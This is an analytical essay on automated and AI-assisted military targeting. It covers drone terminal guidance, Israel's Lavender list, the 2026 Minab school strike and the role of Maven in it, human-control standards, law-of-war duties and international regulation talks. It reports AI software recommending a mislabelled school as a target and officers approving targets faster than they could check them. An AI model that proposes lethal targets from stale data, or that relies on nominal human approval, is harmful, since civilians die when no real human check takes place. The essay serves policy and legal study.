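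The Army cancelled the missile version in 2003, after Northrop Grumman had built about 1,100 BATs. The company adapted the design into Viper Strike, a small drone-launched weapon that follows a laser spot, so that a person picks the target. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for armour with its own radar. The Royal Air Force also added laser guidance to it for Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to select each target.

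In both cases, engineers put a person back into a task they had already automated, because the new wars took place among civilians. This counts against the view that human control only ever decreases.

### Drones that finish the attack

The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by the picture from its camera. The radio link tends to fail as the drone drops towards a vehicle, because trees and hills block the signal and a jammer on the vehicle is most effective at close range. In a February 2025 RUSI study of the war in Ukraine, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

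Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack if it loses its link to the pilot, but the pilot must still find the vehicle, identify it and mark it on the screen. The drone's software stores that patch of the picture, looks for it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h reaches the target in 18 seconds, and nobody can call it off during that time.

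An artillery crew gives up more control than this when it fires. It cannot recall the shell, which often lands half a minute or more later, and it usually has not seen the target. The drone's pilot saw the vehicle 18 seconds before impact. The remaining dangers are that the software switches from the marked vehicle to a similar one, or that somebody walks up to the marked vehicle in those seconds.

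The published hit rates are high but uncertain. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine. The two claims are at least consistent, since a hit takes an average of 1.3 drones at a 75 per cent success rate and almost seven at 15 per cent.

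Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters in October 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and predicted about 80 per cent with AI. From that baseline, the improvement would be closer to twofold than fivefold. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, advertises a two- to fourfold gain. None of these numbers comes from a published trial with comparable pilots, targets and jamming.

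### Drones that also select the target

To select a target by itself, a drone must also take over the pilot's job of recognising a vehicle that nobody has marked and deciding to attack it. The evidence that drones do this in combat is thinner than the evidence for terminal guidance, and most of it comes from interested parties.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of military object and had carried out some attacks without human involvement. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets and runs on a commercial Nvidia processor. The service had components to examine, so its description of the hardware is probably sound, though it also wants to draw attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Even if the drone can select its own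 targets, a pilot may still choose them on most flights.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a person or software chose the target. A drone that hits a tank after losing its link looks the same whether a pilot marked the tank or the software picked it. In 2021, a UN panel reported that the Turkish Kargu-2, used in Libya, could attack without a data connection to its operator. Readers have argued since then about whether one actually selected and attacked a person. Settling the question would require the drone's own records or an account from its crew.

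### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza the Israeli army used software to propose targets, which officers then approved. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in a day.

Another system, Lavender, deals with people. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in an investigation for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army approved general use of the list after officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer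 recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Abraham's sources say the typical mistakes were police officers, civil-defence workers, relatives of fighters, and people who had the same name as a fighter or a phone that once belonged to one. Most of these people would have been men, so the 20-second check that a target was male would have caught few of the errors.

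The 20 seconds spent on each name reflected staffing and priorities, not the need to stop an incoming missile. At that speed, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working 40 hours a week would have needed a little over nine weeks, which a commander might well find too slow in a war.

The Israeli army disputes the account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify people as terrorists, and stated that analysts must examine each target independently. Both versions could be partly true, because an army can require an independent examination that a busy officer completes in 20 seconds. The existence of the two systems is well established. The error rate and review time come from anonymous testimony that is detailed and fairly consistent, but nobody outside the army has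 been able to compare it with the army's records.

More time would not always help. In Airwars' fictional strike, the software gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to class him as an enemy fighter. Part of the case against him is a text message that software has translated from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and the duty translator is unavailable. Even with an hour instead of three minutes, the analyst couldn't tell whether the translation was right.

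### The school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 168.

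The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite pictures dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then the site also had playgrounds and brightly painted walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target (Just Security).

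In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. Each review probably made the building's entry look more trustworthy, although none added recent information.

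This much is fairly well established, even though the US military has not formally accepted responsibility. The dispute is over what the software contributed.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the mistake entirely to people, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources describe the naval compound as a "deliberate" target, which people had probably placed on a list that US Central Command compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Anything odd would have gone to image-comparison software, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that.

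The Decoder reports a much larger role for AI, stating that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside the Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets, contrary to early accounts. The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select targets independently.

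Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation could reconcile most of the conflicting accounts of whether AI or people picked the target. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. People may therefore have put the site on a long list years earlier, and software may have moved it to a short one, in which case both accounts would be partly correct.

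The Bloomberg account is the best available but isn't settled, because it comes from people involved in an internal inquiry that the Pentagon had still not published by late November. David Petraeus, the retired general, has said that a person made the final decision. That was his own assessment, and it fits every version of events, including those in which the person had little influence.

It is also unclear how long anyone looked at the Minab entry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists "compressed targeting timelines" among the failures that Bloomberg's sources identified. EconoTimes adds that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. But the enemy did not set the deadline for review. The strike came on the first day of a war that the United States and Israel had chosen to start, and the building had been on file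 for years. If 50 reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day for the two days beforehand, they could have spent 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers.

The people best placed to use that time may also have been missing. The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. EconoTimes reports that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

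The UN mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. It blamed the failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was still a military objective. In the same passage, quoted in Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it described an attacker "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That reasoning does not depend on whether AI was involved. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

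Software could have helped prevent the strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that such platforms can flag old data and prompt a further check, so if staff did feed in outdated data, the failure was preventable. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to help Maven reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Presumably the earlier checks were missing, weak or switched off.

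Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself. That may be wise, since a wrong automatic correction could relabel a school as a barracks. It also means a person still has to act on a warning like the analyst's 2019 note.

### Two ways to lose influence

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The witnesses were at least as worried about military staffs that still approve every strike as about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, the focus of much of the public debate. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could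 recognise a wrong recommendation and act before it did harm.

A weapon such as the BAT is designed so that nobody can approve or stop a particular attack once the weapon is searching. This design is comparatively easy to detect and regulate, because an inspector can ask what the weapon does without a communications link, and a government can forbid that mode or restrict it to places without civilians.

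When staff approve targets faster than they can check them, they lose influence over the decision, even though every procedure remains in place and an inspector would still find a trained officer, a screen and a signature. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether a person exercised any real judgment before a strike.

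Arithmetic can at least expose the worst cases. The number of targets that a staff can check properly is:

targets checked = reviewers × minutes available ÷ minutes per proper check

If 20 reviewers each work for 12 hours and a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 480 targets. If they approve 1,000, at least 520 didn't get a proper check. Maven handles approvals as digital forms, so it could presumably also record how long each file was open. A time of nine seconds would be good evidence that nobody read the file, although a longer time wouldn't prove that somebody had.

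Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged the commission to look beyond a system's degree of autonomy and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These are better questions than whether a human was "in the loop", though asking the first two would not have revealed the error at Minab. The statistical inference there may have worked correctly on a false label that people had supplied.

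The two ways people lose influence also call for different remedies. A reliable radio link and an abort command would give people more control over a searching weapon, but would do almost nothing to help an overloaded staff, which needs fewer targets, more reviewers or information from outside the system.

### Can automation improve identification?

Defenders of automated targeting argue that it can spare civilians, because tired people make mistakes that software would not. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make the error that occurred at Minab. Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have shown the wall and the new entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school, which was even included in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters.

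Older cases support this well. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. According to the US military's investigation, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates about a minute before firing, and nobody there realised that they matched the hospital's, although software could have compared the two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second.

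Prolonged human observation does not guarantee a correct identification either. In August 2021 American drone operators followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours, decided that he was preparing a bomb attack, and killed him and nine other civilians. They had interpreted each new observation as support for what they already believed.

These cases show that software could catch certain mistakes, but they do not show that the systems in use make fewer mistakes overall. In one of the few published comparisons, soldiers did better than the software. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system of 2026. They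 are still a reason not to assume that the machine is the better observer, especially in conditions that differ from its training.

In the Minab case, software that could have compared the pictures was instead, according to Bloomberg, recommending targets from mislabelled records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

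The defence is strongest for software that can only hold targets for review. A program that checks approved targets against lists of schools and hospitals, and holds any match for review, can delay a legitimate strike but cannot add a wrong target to the list. It can be worthwhile without exceptional accuracy, at least for buildings, because they will still be there an hour later. It could still do harm indirectly if it raised so many false alarms that staff ignored them, as may happen with a counter-battery radar, or if staff came to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a site was clear.

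Software that proposes targets needs much stronger evidence behind it. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But the public learns of most serious car crashes and can calculate how often they happen for the distance driven. Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate a comparable rate for air strikes. Lewis argues that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

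A larger number of attacks could also cancel out a real improvement in accuracy. If a staff halves its error rate but strikes four times as many targets, it will hit twice as many wrong ones. The error rate may not stay low, either. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A staff that keeps producing targets at the same rate after that will probably have to accept weaker evidence for each one.

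## Responsibility when the decision is made in advance

Three duties in the law of war matter most when people decide on attacks in advance. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the danger to civilians, such as checking a target against a list of hospitals.

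### What a rule can settle beforehand

A rule can often settle distinction in advance if the target is military by nature, such as a howitzer. A house usually becomes a military target only while the enemy uses it for military purposes, so a rule that classifies it correctly in June may be wrong by July. A soldier becomes protected at the moment of surrender, and somebody has to notice the surrender. Even with a howitzer, a rule that relies on a radar fix can be a problem because the gun may have moved before the shells land.

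Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because both the military advantage and the expected civilian harm can change. Destroying a mortar is worth more while it is shelling a crossing full of troops than an hour later, when the crossing is empty. Meanwhile, the farm next to the mortar may have filled with refugees. If the worst plausible harm would be acceptable even for the least valuable target the rule covers, a commander can still decide in advance. This is often the case at sea or in an empty desert, but seldom in a town, where somebody will usually have to weigh the harm against the advantage at the time.

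Software can carry out some precautions, such as checking every target against a no-strike list. But the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also suggests reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives, and confirming during the attack that the object is the intended one. Nobody can do these things three weeks before the attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined but the United States has not, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A rule written in advance can meet that duty only if a person or a machine can still notice the mistake and stop the attack.

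### AI-assisted counterfire

In the second part of the Lieber Institute article on counterfire, Ezekannagha applies these duties to Maven, the TITAN ground station and the ASTARTE airspace software. Ezekannagha follows the Pentagon's manual, so the analysis is an American reading of the law, and assumes that the systems have passed legal review.

Enemy artillery as a category is a lawful target because its only function is military. Ezekannagha therefore focuses on whether the gun is still where the radar located it, what else is there, and how much checking the law requires in the time available. When an enemy battery has just fired, the staff may have to act on incomplete information, and the commander may lawfully take fewer precautions if he or she judges in good faith. More precautions are usually feasible against guns that have not yet fired, and the law then requires them.

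Better tools raise the legal standard that commanders must meet. The manual requires them to assess in good faith the information available to them, and software makes more information available. Suppose a staff has two minutes to return fire, and comparing a coordinate with a map of schools used to take ten. Skipping the comparison was lawful because making it wasn't feasible. If software can make it in a second, the staff no longer has that excuse. Ezekannagha thinks that commanders must understand the tools they have and build them into their procedures, but doesn't think that they must accept every recommendation or that the law requires any particular technology.

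This reasoning works best when the enemy sets the deadline. A commander who chooses a short deadline for a strike on a building has much less claim to the same tolerance, since the commander could have made more checks feasible by waiting.

Ezekannagha also accepts that a commander can put proportionality into standing guidance, for example by specifying how much to fire at each type of target. To maintain that guidance, Ezekannagha recommends regular checks of the databases, a named person at each level who is responsible for updates, and rules about who may change a no-strike list. Without this upkeep, a unit could break the law repeatedly even if each commander acted in good faith. The upkeep is demanding, since staff reviewed the entry in the Minab database several times without correcting it.

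### When an approval is only formal

According to Ezekannagha, none of the three systems raises a human-in-the-loop concern, because none "pushes the fire button". But Ezekannagha applies a stricter test to the amount of force. If operators cannot change or override the fire order that the software generates, the software has in effect made the legal judgement, even if a person formally authorises the attack. Ezekannagha concludes that operators should be able to edit fire orders and should be trained well enough to evaluate them independently.

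The fire-button test seems inadequate, and the stricter test, which requires that an officer be able to edit the order, is better. In Kirby and Nelson's sample plan from 1998, a battalion answered one detection with 108 cluster shells. An officer who can only accept or refuse such an order cannot choose a smaller attack that would spare the nearby houses.

An edit button is not enough by itself, though, because an officer with 20 seconds and no picture of the target has little basis for changing the number. The staff who approved the Minab strike could presumably have removed the school from the list, but anyone who believed the label had no reason to. Editing is also not always necessary. An officer who has good independent information and can refuse the whole attack makes a real decision about whether to strike.

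Ezekannagha's claim is right, but the ability to edit is only part of the test. A formal approval adds no human judgement if the person giving it lacks the power, time or information to decide differently. Whether an attack without such judgement is unlawful is a separate question.

### Does the law require a person to judge each attack?

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that the treaty rules on precautions require an analysis but don't specify who or what must carry it out. He argues that a machine may one day do it as well as a person, or better, and that governments disagree too widely to infer a ban from their practice. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the focus on humans as "merely a product of the history" of the law.

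The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes the opposite view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it argued that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that any AI system they use must leave them able to make those judgements.

The treaty's wording supports the ICRC's view. Additional Protocol I addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only have meant people. Governments have also moved somewhat towards that view since Jensen wrote. An ICRC submission to the UN secretary-general quotes a 2023 report in which the UN's expert group agreed that control over autonomous weapons is needed to comply with all three duties.

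But control need not mean judging every shot. Britain told the expert group in 2019 that people establish control through many safeguards throughout a weapon's life. Navies have used the Phalanx in automatic mode for decades, and few lawyers regard that as illegal.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. A captain who switches on the Phalanx for ten minutes as missiles approach has judged a particular situation, even though the gun may then fire at several targets. That is not true of a commander who authorises a howitzer to fire at any mortar in a district for three weeks. Treating those three weeks as a single attack would meet the wording of a rule that requires judgement over each attack but defeat its purpose.

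Jensen's argument also depends on machines that can do the analysis. Software can compare a coordinate with a list, but nobody has shown that it can weigh the lives of a family against the value of destroying a mortar in an unfamiliar case. Until it can, whoever switches the weapon on has to make sure that the conditions of use keep its attacks lawful. Jensen and the ICRC may be closer on that practical point than their legal theories suggest.

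### Instructions recorded in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders bind autonomous weapons with an "advance control directive". The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise make the difficult choices before the fighting, with expert advice and without time pressure.

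Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with machines that people cannot follow well because they act too fast, act in large numbers at once, or, like underwater drones on long patrols, do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Before signing a directive, commanders would work with the machine in trials and simulations. A simulation can slow down a fast machine so that people can examine each decision, or speed up a slow one. After an accident, investigators could compare what the machine did with what the commander had authorised.

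This would improve on setting zones and thresholds separately, because one commander would sign the whole combination and have to consider what the weapon might hit. The US Navy's pre-deployment boards for Aegis already do something similar.

The medical analogy has two weaknesses. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander imposes risks on villagers who never agreed to the directive. A doctor reading the patient's instructions at the bedside can also notice that the patient did not foresee this illness, but no one makes that check before an automatic howitzer fires. Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough, and leaves the specific legal and operational limits to others.

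### One mistaken strike

Suppose an army authorises a howitzer to fire automatically at any mortar its radar detects in a certain zone. Three weeks later, villagers inside the zone celebrate a holiday with fireworks launched from tubes. The radar classes the first firework as a mortar bomb, the howitzer fires, and nine people die.

| Person | Part in the strike | What the person did not know or could not do |
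|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Noted in a test report that fireworks can register as mortar bombs | Did not know where the army would use the radar |
| Officer who set the zone | Drew it over a village whose residents had fled | Did not know about the fireworks problem, or that the residents had returned |
| Commander | Approved automatic fire with no end date | Had not heard about either problem |
| Operator | Watched the screen | Could not react in the five seconds before the gun fired |

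Devitt argues that people are morally responsible only if they had the knowledge and capability to decide and could reasonably foresee the result. Nobody in the table clearly meets all these conditions. The engineer knew about the fault but had no say over the zone, while the commander could have cancelled the rule but did not know about the fault. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

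The best reply is that people are also responsible for what they should have found out. Refugees commonly go home when the fighting moves away, so the commander could have foreseen that a permission with no end date might still be in force when the villagers returned. The commander should have limited it or given someone the job of watching for returning residents. Investigators can ask why anyone given that job did nothing, and if nobody was given it, the commander is at fault. Similarly, whoever accepted the radar for service should have restricted its use in response to the engineer's warning in the test report.

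Naming a person at each level, as Ezekannagha proposes, would therefore close much of the gap if that person also has the authority to suspend the rule. A log alone would not, because it has the same limitation as the Link 16 custody rule, which records who controlled a missile but not what that person knew.

The reply is weaker in criminal law. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. The people involved here were mostly careless. Command responsibility, which can make commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, doesn't apply if no subordinate committed one. A prosecutor would have a better case if somebody had told the commander that families were returning and the commander had left the rule in force. That argument would resemble the UN mission's reasoning on Minab, which relied on awareness of a substantial risk.

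This part of the responsibility gap existed before automation. A captain personally ordered the missile launch that destroyed Iran Air 655 and killed 290 people, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. A state can be held responsible for the actions of its armed forces even when no individual has committed a crime, and the same would apply to the howitzer.

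Automation adds the danger that blame will fall on the operator, the last person near the weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". That rightly rules out blaming the software, but it does not divide the blame fairly. The operator in this example could not have prevented the first shot, but might well have shared responsibility for a second if the gun had fired again a minute later.

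### The US directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official quoted by NOTUS, however, cited the directive as maintaining that an operator has always been in the loop.

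Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from the approved ones. This requirement sensibly guards against moving a reliable weapon into a setting where it is no longer reliable, but it applies to the weapon's approved uses, so a village slowly filling with people would not trigger a new review.

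Some defensive systems do not need the senior review. The exemption covers local defence of crewed vehicles and occupied bases against urgent or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises the system and it selects only objects, not people, as targets. The Phalanx fits this description well. The exemption also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the base it protects. Calling Golden Dome local defence would stretch the term a long way, so an automatic mode for its orbital interceptors would presumably need the full review.

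Fire-and-forget missiles and missiles that lock on after launch can count as semi-autonomous under the directive. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A sensor-to-seeker missile sent at a particular ship would therefore normally count as semi-autonomous, even though its seeker makes the final match. Because the definition is based on what the weapon is intended to engage, the missile does not change category if it hits the wrong ship. A munition that searches an area for any tank would probably count as autonomous, unless the operator had already selected a specific column.

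The directive also requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get input from an operator. A weapon whose link has failed must stop, because it cannot reach an operator. This limit is more useful than "appropriate" judgement, which a commander can interpret in many ways. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, ethics and security.

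On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published update. The paper recommends that the new version cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the munitions. That would clearly include an automatic counterfire network. It would probably still exclude Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person approves each attack, however briefly. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul.

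Congress could make the human role harder to change by writing it into statute, which only Congress can amend, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

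### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The UN and the ICRC want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) would limit the others to targets that are military by nature. It has also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

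These limits would allow a ship to defend itself against missiles. They could also allow a weapon to search a restricted area for tanks, but not for buildings that the enemy might be using. An automatic howitzer aimed at enemy mortars might meet the limit on targets but fail those on predictability and supervision, as in the village with the fireworks. The limits therefore follow the law of distinction fairly closely. Their main weakness is that a supervisor may not have time to intervene when the target is a fast missile, so a strict reading of "in time" could rule out the defensive systems that the ICRC seems willing to accept.

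The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

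The conference instead gave the convention's expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to produce a text, but the states that blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty can also prevent its adoption.

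| | Defence against incoming missiles | Weapons that select a target after launch |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | No senior review for supervised local defence against objects | Senior review, unless an operator has already selected the target or group |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits, under effective supervision | Banned if unpredictable or aimed at people; otherwise limited to targets that are military by nature |
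| UN talks | No new binding rule; draft due by the end of 2028 | No new binding rule; draft due by the end of 2028 |

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) judged that the experts' existing draft captured much of what states had agreed, but the ICRC wanted several more elements in any treaty. Much of what a treaty covers will depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. UN guidance describes such weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty with that definition would cover an automatic howitzer but not the use of Lavender to propose targets, because an officer formally approved each name.

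## Effects on tactics, deception and escalation

A force that expects an attack within minutes of being detected may move right after firing, spread out, hide, keep its radios quiet or use decoys. Ukraine provides the best evidence, because both sides watch the front constantly with drones and can attack much of what they find.

### Guns and headquarters in Ukraine

Ukrainian regulations had a battery of four to six guns deploy about 50 metres apart and fire together. Colonel Serhiy Musiyenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's artillery, says in 112.ua's *The Defense Forces have changed the tactics of artillery use* that the army has since changed its tactics. At the old spacing, a salvo that damages everything within 75 metres of its aim point could damage four guns. *Strategic positional deadlock*, from SCEEUS, a Stockholm research centre on Eastern Europe, describes satellite links that let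 guns work singly, up to 500 metres apart, so that the same salvo could damage only one. However, ammunition lorries must then visit up to six places instead of one, and a drone may follow any of them.

Firing a howitzer reveals its position to counter-battery radar, but driving it away after each shot makes it easy for a drone to spot on the road. Trench Art's *Dug In and Camouflaged, Russian Artillery Is 'Quite Hard to Destroy'*, a blog post, counts more than 900 Russian self-propelled howitzers knocked out in the first 39 months of the full-scale war, nearly half of those in service at the start. It argues that hidden guns now survive much better than mobile ones. The losses alone don't prove this, because mobile guns may have done more of the fighting.

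In a 2023 RUSI study, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds reported that Russia had moved its major headquarters out of range of Ukraine's guided rockets and into hardened buildings. It had also connected them to the civilian telephone network and to field cables, which reveal much less than radios do.

ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence institute, estimates that the "kill zone" is perhaps 35–40 km deep and finds that the safe rear area, once 10–15 km behind the front, has largely vanished. Defenders survive in small, scattered groups, sometimes in positions for one person, and attackers mostly carry out local raids. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* attributes this to "battlefield transparency", which makes surprise hard to achieve.

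These effects are well documented, but people still fly most of the drones and approve most of the artillery fire, so the effects are evidence about fast detection and attack, and only weak evidence about removing people from the chain. The effects may also fade. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* warns that defences against drones are improving rapidly, and that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for resources.

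Sensors have to adapt too, because a radar that transmits can be found and a large one is hard to move. Ebbutt's *Conflict lessons show need for small, distributed C-UAV radars, says Leonardo* quotes a Leonardo executive who says that attackers often know where the big air-defence radars are and can overwhelm them with drones. He recommends networks of small, mobile radars, which his company sells, but the advice matches what the gun crews have done.

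Cheap methods of hiding can also work against advanced sensors. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, cites two older examples: al-Qaeda used couriers and paper to avoid American eavesdropping, and Hezbollah hid rocket launch sites under fire-suppression blankets in 2006.

### Decoys and false signals

A targeting rule responds to measurements such as speed, shape, heat or a radio signal. An opponent who learns which measurements matter can imitate them with decoys, which make the system waste ammunition or reveal its position. The opponent can also alter real targets so that they no longer fit the rule and the system ignores them.

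An enemy may want to provoke counter-battery fire. RUSI's *Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine* describes a Russian tactic called shock-fire, which provokes an enemy into firing and then strikes the guns that fired. The Russians have used some form of it in Ukraine. An artillery unit that answers every detected shot is easy to provoke, whether a machine or a standing order triggers the response. An officer who can decide to hold fire has a chance of avoiding the trap.

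Ukraine's wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher are the best-known recent decoys. According to a Washington Post report from August 2022, reprinted in the Press Herald, Russian drones spotted what looked like launchers and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at them. The decoys drew at least ten Kalibr missiles, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Situation Report*, at a time when Ukraine had 16 real launchers at the front. If there were one decoy for each real launcher, an attacker that could not tell them apart would waste half of its missiles.

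The count comes from American and Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing the success, but the Post also reviewed photographs of the replicas. A US diplomat said at the time that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. If the Russians believed their own claims, the decoys corrupted the "assess" step as well as using up missiles.

Those decoys fooled a chain run by people, so they don't show that machines are easier to deceive. A fixed rule is particularly weak because it responds the same way every time. An enemy can send something cheap, see whether it draws fire, change one feature and try again. A crew might become suspicious after the third attempt, but a machine will detect the pattern only if somebody has programmed it to look for it.

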